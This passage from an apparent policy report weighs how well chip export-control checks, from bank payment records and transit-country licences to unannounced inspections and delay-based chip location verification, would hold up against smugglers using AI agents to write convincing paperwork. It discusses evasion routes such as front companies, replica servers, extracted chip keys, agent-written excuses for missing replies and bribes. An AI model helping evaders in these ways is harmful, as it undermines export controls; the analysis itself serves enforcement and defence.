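Identity verification probably limits the size of a network of companies more than it protects any one company. British directors receive a personal code that links their appointments. If officials looked closely at anyone who ran more than ten companies, a network of 250 companies would need at least 25 verified people to avoid that scrutiny. An agent can keep 250 sets of records consistent, but it would still have to recruit those people and keep them quiet.

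### Bank payments

Banks record which account made a payment, and the buyer can't change those records, however well an AI agent explains the payment. In the ALX and Earthmade cases, the payments allegedly did not match the customers named in the export papers.

A bank may never see the export papers, but the seller has both the invoice and the name on the incoming transfer. The seller could therefore require the declared end user to pay from its own account, and could ask the receiving bank to confirm the account holder's name with the paying bank. These checks would have hindered ALX's customers, if prosecutors describe them accurately.

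Checking that the payer's name matches the order might not have stopped Company-1, which bought servers from Super Micro and supposedly paid for them as an ordinary customer. A front company that pays from its own account passes this check, so someone has to ask where it got the money. Its bank is best placed to find out, but the seller may never learn the answer if the bank is in another country or doesn't want to lose the customer.

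Arnold recommends a secure government database in which banks would pool transaction records, with customers' names replaced by codes. This could expose a company whose payments look normal to each of its banks but odd when combined. It would also collect a great deal of information about honest customers. AI makes such a database more practical to search, but also makes it easier for evaders to supply plausible invoices for each payment. The pooled records would give investigators an advantage over evaders, provided someone reviews the search results before the money is gone.

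### Licences for transit countries

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for sales to five transit countries, so an official reviews the sale before it goes ahead and can wait, ask for more information, have the site inspected, or refuse. This review doesn't make the buyer's documents any more truthful, but without it an order could go ahead once the seller was satisfied.

The five countries match past routes well, since most of the court cases involved Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. But some of the Keelung servers went through Japan, which is not one of the five. And a smuggler who describes chips as adapters, as in the Gatekeeper case, won't apply for a licence to ship them.

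Smugglers can also move to a sixth country, though the Commerce Department can add countries to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the department has published no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. It also asks how much of the problem licences can solve compared with better enforcement of existing rules.

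AI agents would make applications easier to prepare and probably improve the weak ones. Licensing officers can use similar tools to compare each application with earlier ones. The robustness of the new requirement therefore depends mostly on how often officers look for evidence outside the application file, and they need colleagues abroad to do that.

### Inspections and the people to carry them out

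An inspection checks whether the hardware is at the location stated in the paperwork. An agent cannot fake this by writing text, though people can deceive inspectors with replicas, as in the Super Micro case.

That deception would be much harder if inspectors arrived without notice and tested the machines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear material, because otherwise a company can rearrange the site first. Testing helps because a replica with a genuine-looking label still can't run a calculation that needs eight Nvidia chips.

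Testing a small random sample of servers is a good way to detect large-scale diversion, which accounts for most of the value in the court cases, but a poor way to detect a small theft. If a data centre claims 1,000 servers and 100 are fake, an inspector who switches on 22 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If only ten are fake, the chance falls to about 20 percent, and the inspector would need to test about 206 servers to raise it to 90 percent.

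Even a perfect inspection shows only what was there that day. The owner could ship the servers to China afterwards, and inspectors who returned would find them missing but would not get them back. The buyer might then lose its supplier, and anyone a court could reach might go to prison, but the organiser would already have the money.

Unannounced visits also need staff. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. In recent years it has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, including a single officer in Singapore who covers Southeast Asia. At two visits a week, that officer could make about 100 a year, and those visits would have to cover every kind of controlled good in the region. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the bureau's resources extremely constrained.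 *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, mentions reported staff shortages and recommends more money and closer work with the FBI.

Some companies also inspect sites themselves, and Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. A seller's inspectors can add visits, but they work for a company that earns money from the customer. AI could help officials choose which sites to visit by ranking orders, payments and past visits. It could also help a suspicious site prepare its records, which is another reason to test the machines.

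### Location checks built into chips

Governments may be able to reduce the number of visits by requiring an AI chip to answer a message quickly, which would show roughly where it is. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, considered such delay-based methods the most promising. GPS is less suitable because an evader can fake its signals, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

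To check a chip's location, a trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore by fibre.

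Congestion and indirect routes add delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, so converting time into distance is imprecise. Measurements from several landmarks improve the estimate. These errors mostly hurt honest users, because delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. An AI agent can't use persuasion to make a distant chip seem nearer, since that would require the signal to travel faster.

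Location verification is still approximate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so it can't enforce the rules on rented computing power.

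The secret key is the weak point because someone with physical access to a chip might extract it, Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A machine in a permitted country could then respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests. The main threat would be a determined state laboratory. A model's skill at finding software flaws might help the laboratory attack the firmware, but skill at writing convincing emails would not.

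Evaders could also use agents to explain missing replies. Suppose maintenance or network faults kept 1 percent of 100,000 chips from replying on a given day. Someone would have to handle 1,000 legitimate explanations, and an agent could add a plausible one for every smuggled chip. The check would then depend on paperwork again, unless a long gap in replies automatically led to a visit.

Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which combines server data with communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets customers prove the identity and location of their hardware in BIS audits.

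Nvidia sells millions of such chips a year, so 100,000 is probably a small share of those in use. According to Voltgrid News, the company has not said when the system will start or what happens to operators who refuse. The signed replies reportedly work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the system would not have covered the H100s and H200s in the Gatekeeper case. However, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100.

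The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills that Congress may add to the annual defence act, would require some form of checking. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips.

Rehman notes that delay-based checks are one of about four options that phrase covers, and that any one of them would satisfy the requirement. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the others include inspections and attestations by companies. If the department chose company attestations, the law would require another document that an agent could write.

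### Objections to tracking chips

In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its November announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain. The announcement does not establish that tracking is secure, and Nvidia's current tool has not yet been publicly tested against a well-funded attacker.

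Nvidia's more serious objection is about security. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and kill switches in chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. The concern had a basis, since Foster's original plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Supporters answer that checking a chip's location does not require the ability to switch it off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says the draft bill prohibits features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

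Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that evaders could send location messages through intermediate computers. This would defeat a system that only looked up a chip's internet address, but not a delay-based check whose secret key stayed in the chip, because the detour would add time. The article is more convincing when it questions how useful location is, since a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

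Customers may also object to the loss of privacy. A government may already know a data centre's location from a licence application. Operating data are more sensitive, because power use can reveal how heavily a company uses its machines. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that chips already send out data on temperature and power, so verifying location would require little technical change. That answers the engineering objection better than the privacy one. A rule that lets the verifier collect only the signed answer and the time it took would address privacy better.

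Foreign buyers might still distrust an American system and choose other suppliers, which could cost Nvidia sales. At present, though, many buyers seem willing to pay several times the US price for chips they are not allowed to have.

### Insiders and bribes

None of these checks works well if the person running it is helping the evader, as insiders allegedly did in the Super Micro and Keelung cases. AI adds little to this kind of evasion, but it may make it more common if better automated checks leave corrupt employees as the easiest way through.

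Prosecutors in the seven chip cases have not publicly accused an official inspector of taking a bribe, but smugglers could easily afford to pay one. At November's top asking price, 27 smuggled servers could bring a profit of about $76 million. A bribe of $1 million, the amount a Gatekeeper conspirator offered for the release of seized chips, would be little more than 1 percent of that. The threat of prison has to be enough to make everyone whose signature matters refuse such an offer.

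The usual remedy is to avoid depending on one person. If one inspector in 50 would accept a bribe, and officials chose two independently, the chance that both would accept is one in 2,500. Inspectors who work together are not independent, so the second should preferably come from another office. The chips could also send signed replies directly to officials in Washington, which would prevent an inspector in Malaysia from inventing the result, but those officials would still have to act on the replies.

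### Getting chips without evading anything

Some buyers don't need this deception because they can buy legally. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. One, according to Faisal, is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose on Nvidia's list of preferred partners. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is Chinese-controlled, yet Nvidia's public filings class sales to RiCloud AI as domestic.

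Export controls apply when goods leave the country or move between or within foreign countries. FDD notes that Chinese companies operating in the United States can therefore freely buy advanced chips there. Even perfect ownership and location checks, which would identify the Chinese parent and place the chips in California, would not give the seller a legal reason to refuse. The November rule on rented computing power targets overseas data centres, so it does not seem to close this route either.

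The position changes if the chips go abroad, because the transfer may need a licence, depending on the date and the recipient. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS found some Chinese-owned American firms had leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. In December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that another partner works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. Working with a blacklisted entity is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the entity received any chips.

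Companies can also lawfully rent computing power abroad in amounts below the new rule's threshold, run commercial recommender systems, or buy H200s with a licence when both governments allow it. FDD recommends restricting Chinese companies' access to American AI chips wherever they are. Faisal describes one measure Congress is considering that targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

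Closing lawful routes can add to inspectors' work, because some companies that can no longer buy or rent openly may turn to smugglers. Others may give up or use Chinese chips. Closing these routes would also affect tests of AI agents. While the routes are open, an agent asked to obtain computing power for a Chinese company might sensibly recommend a lawful purchase, and an evaluator should not count that as evasion.

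### The checks compared

The ratings below assume that the evader has an agent capable of writing consistent, convincing documents. They also assume that no insider is helping.

| Check | What it depends on | Robustness against AI agents | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The buyer's own words | Weak; moderate if a trustworthy government confirms it | Court cases |
| List screening | An official list and the customer's name | Fairly strong for listed names; weak for new companies | Measurement for listed names; cases and reasoning for new companies |
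| Ownership check | Company documents and registers | Moderate for established companies; weak for new ones with stand-in owners | Cases, and email experiments with company sellers and banks |
| Register identity verification | A real person's face and documents | Moderate for identity; weak for true ownership | Reasoning, with related fraud cases |
| Bank payment controls | The bank's record of who paid | Moderate; stronger if someone compares payments with export papers | Court cases |
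| Licence for a transit country | An application and an official's power to refuse or investigate | Moderate; weak if officers only read the file or the smuggler mislabels the goods | Reasoning from past routes |
| On-site inspection | The hardware | Strong if unannounced and the machines are tested; otherwise weak to moderate | One detailed case and reasoning |
| Chip location verification | A signed reply and the time it takes | Strong for the location of supported chips; no help in identifying users | Physics, prototypes and small-scale tests |
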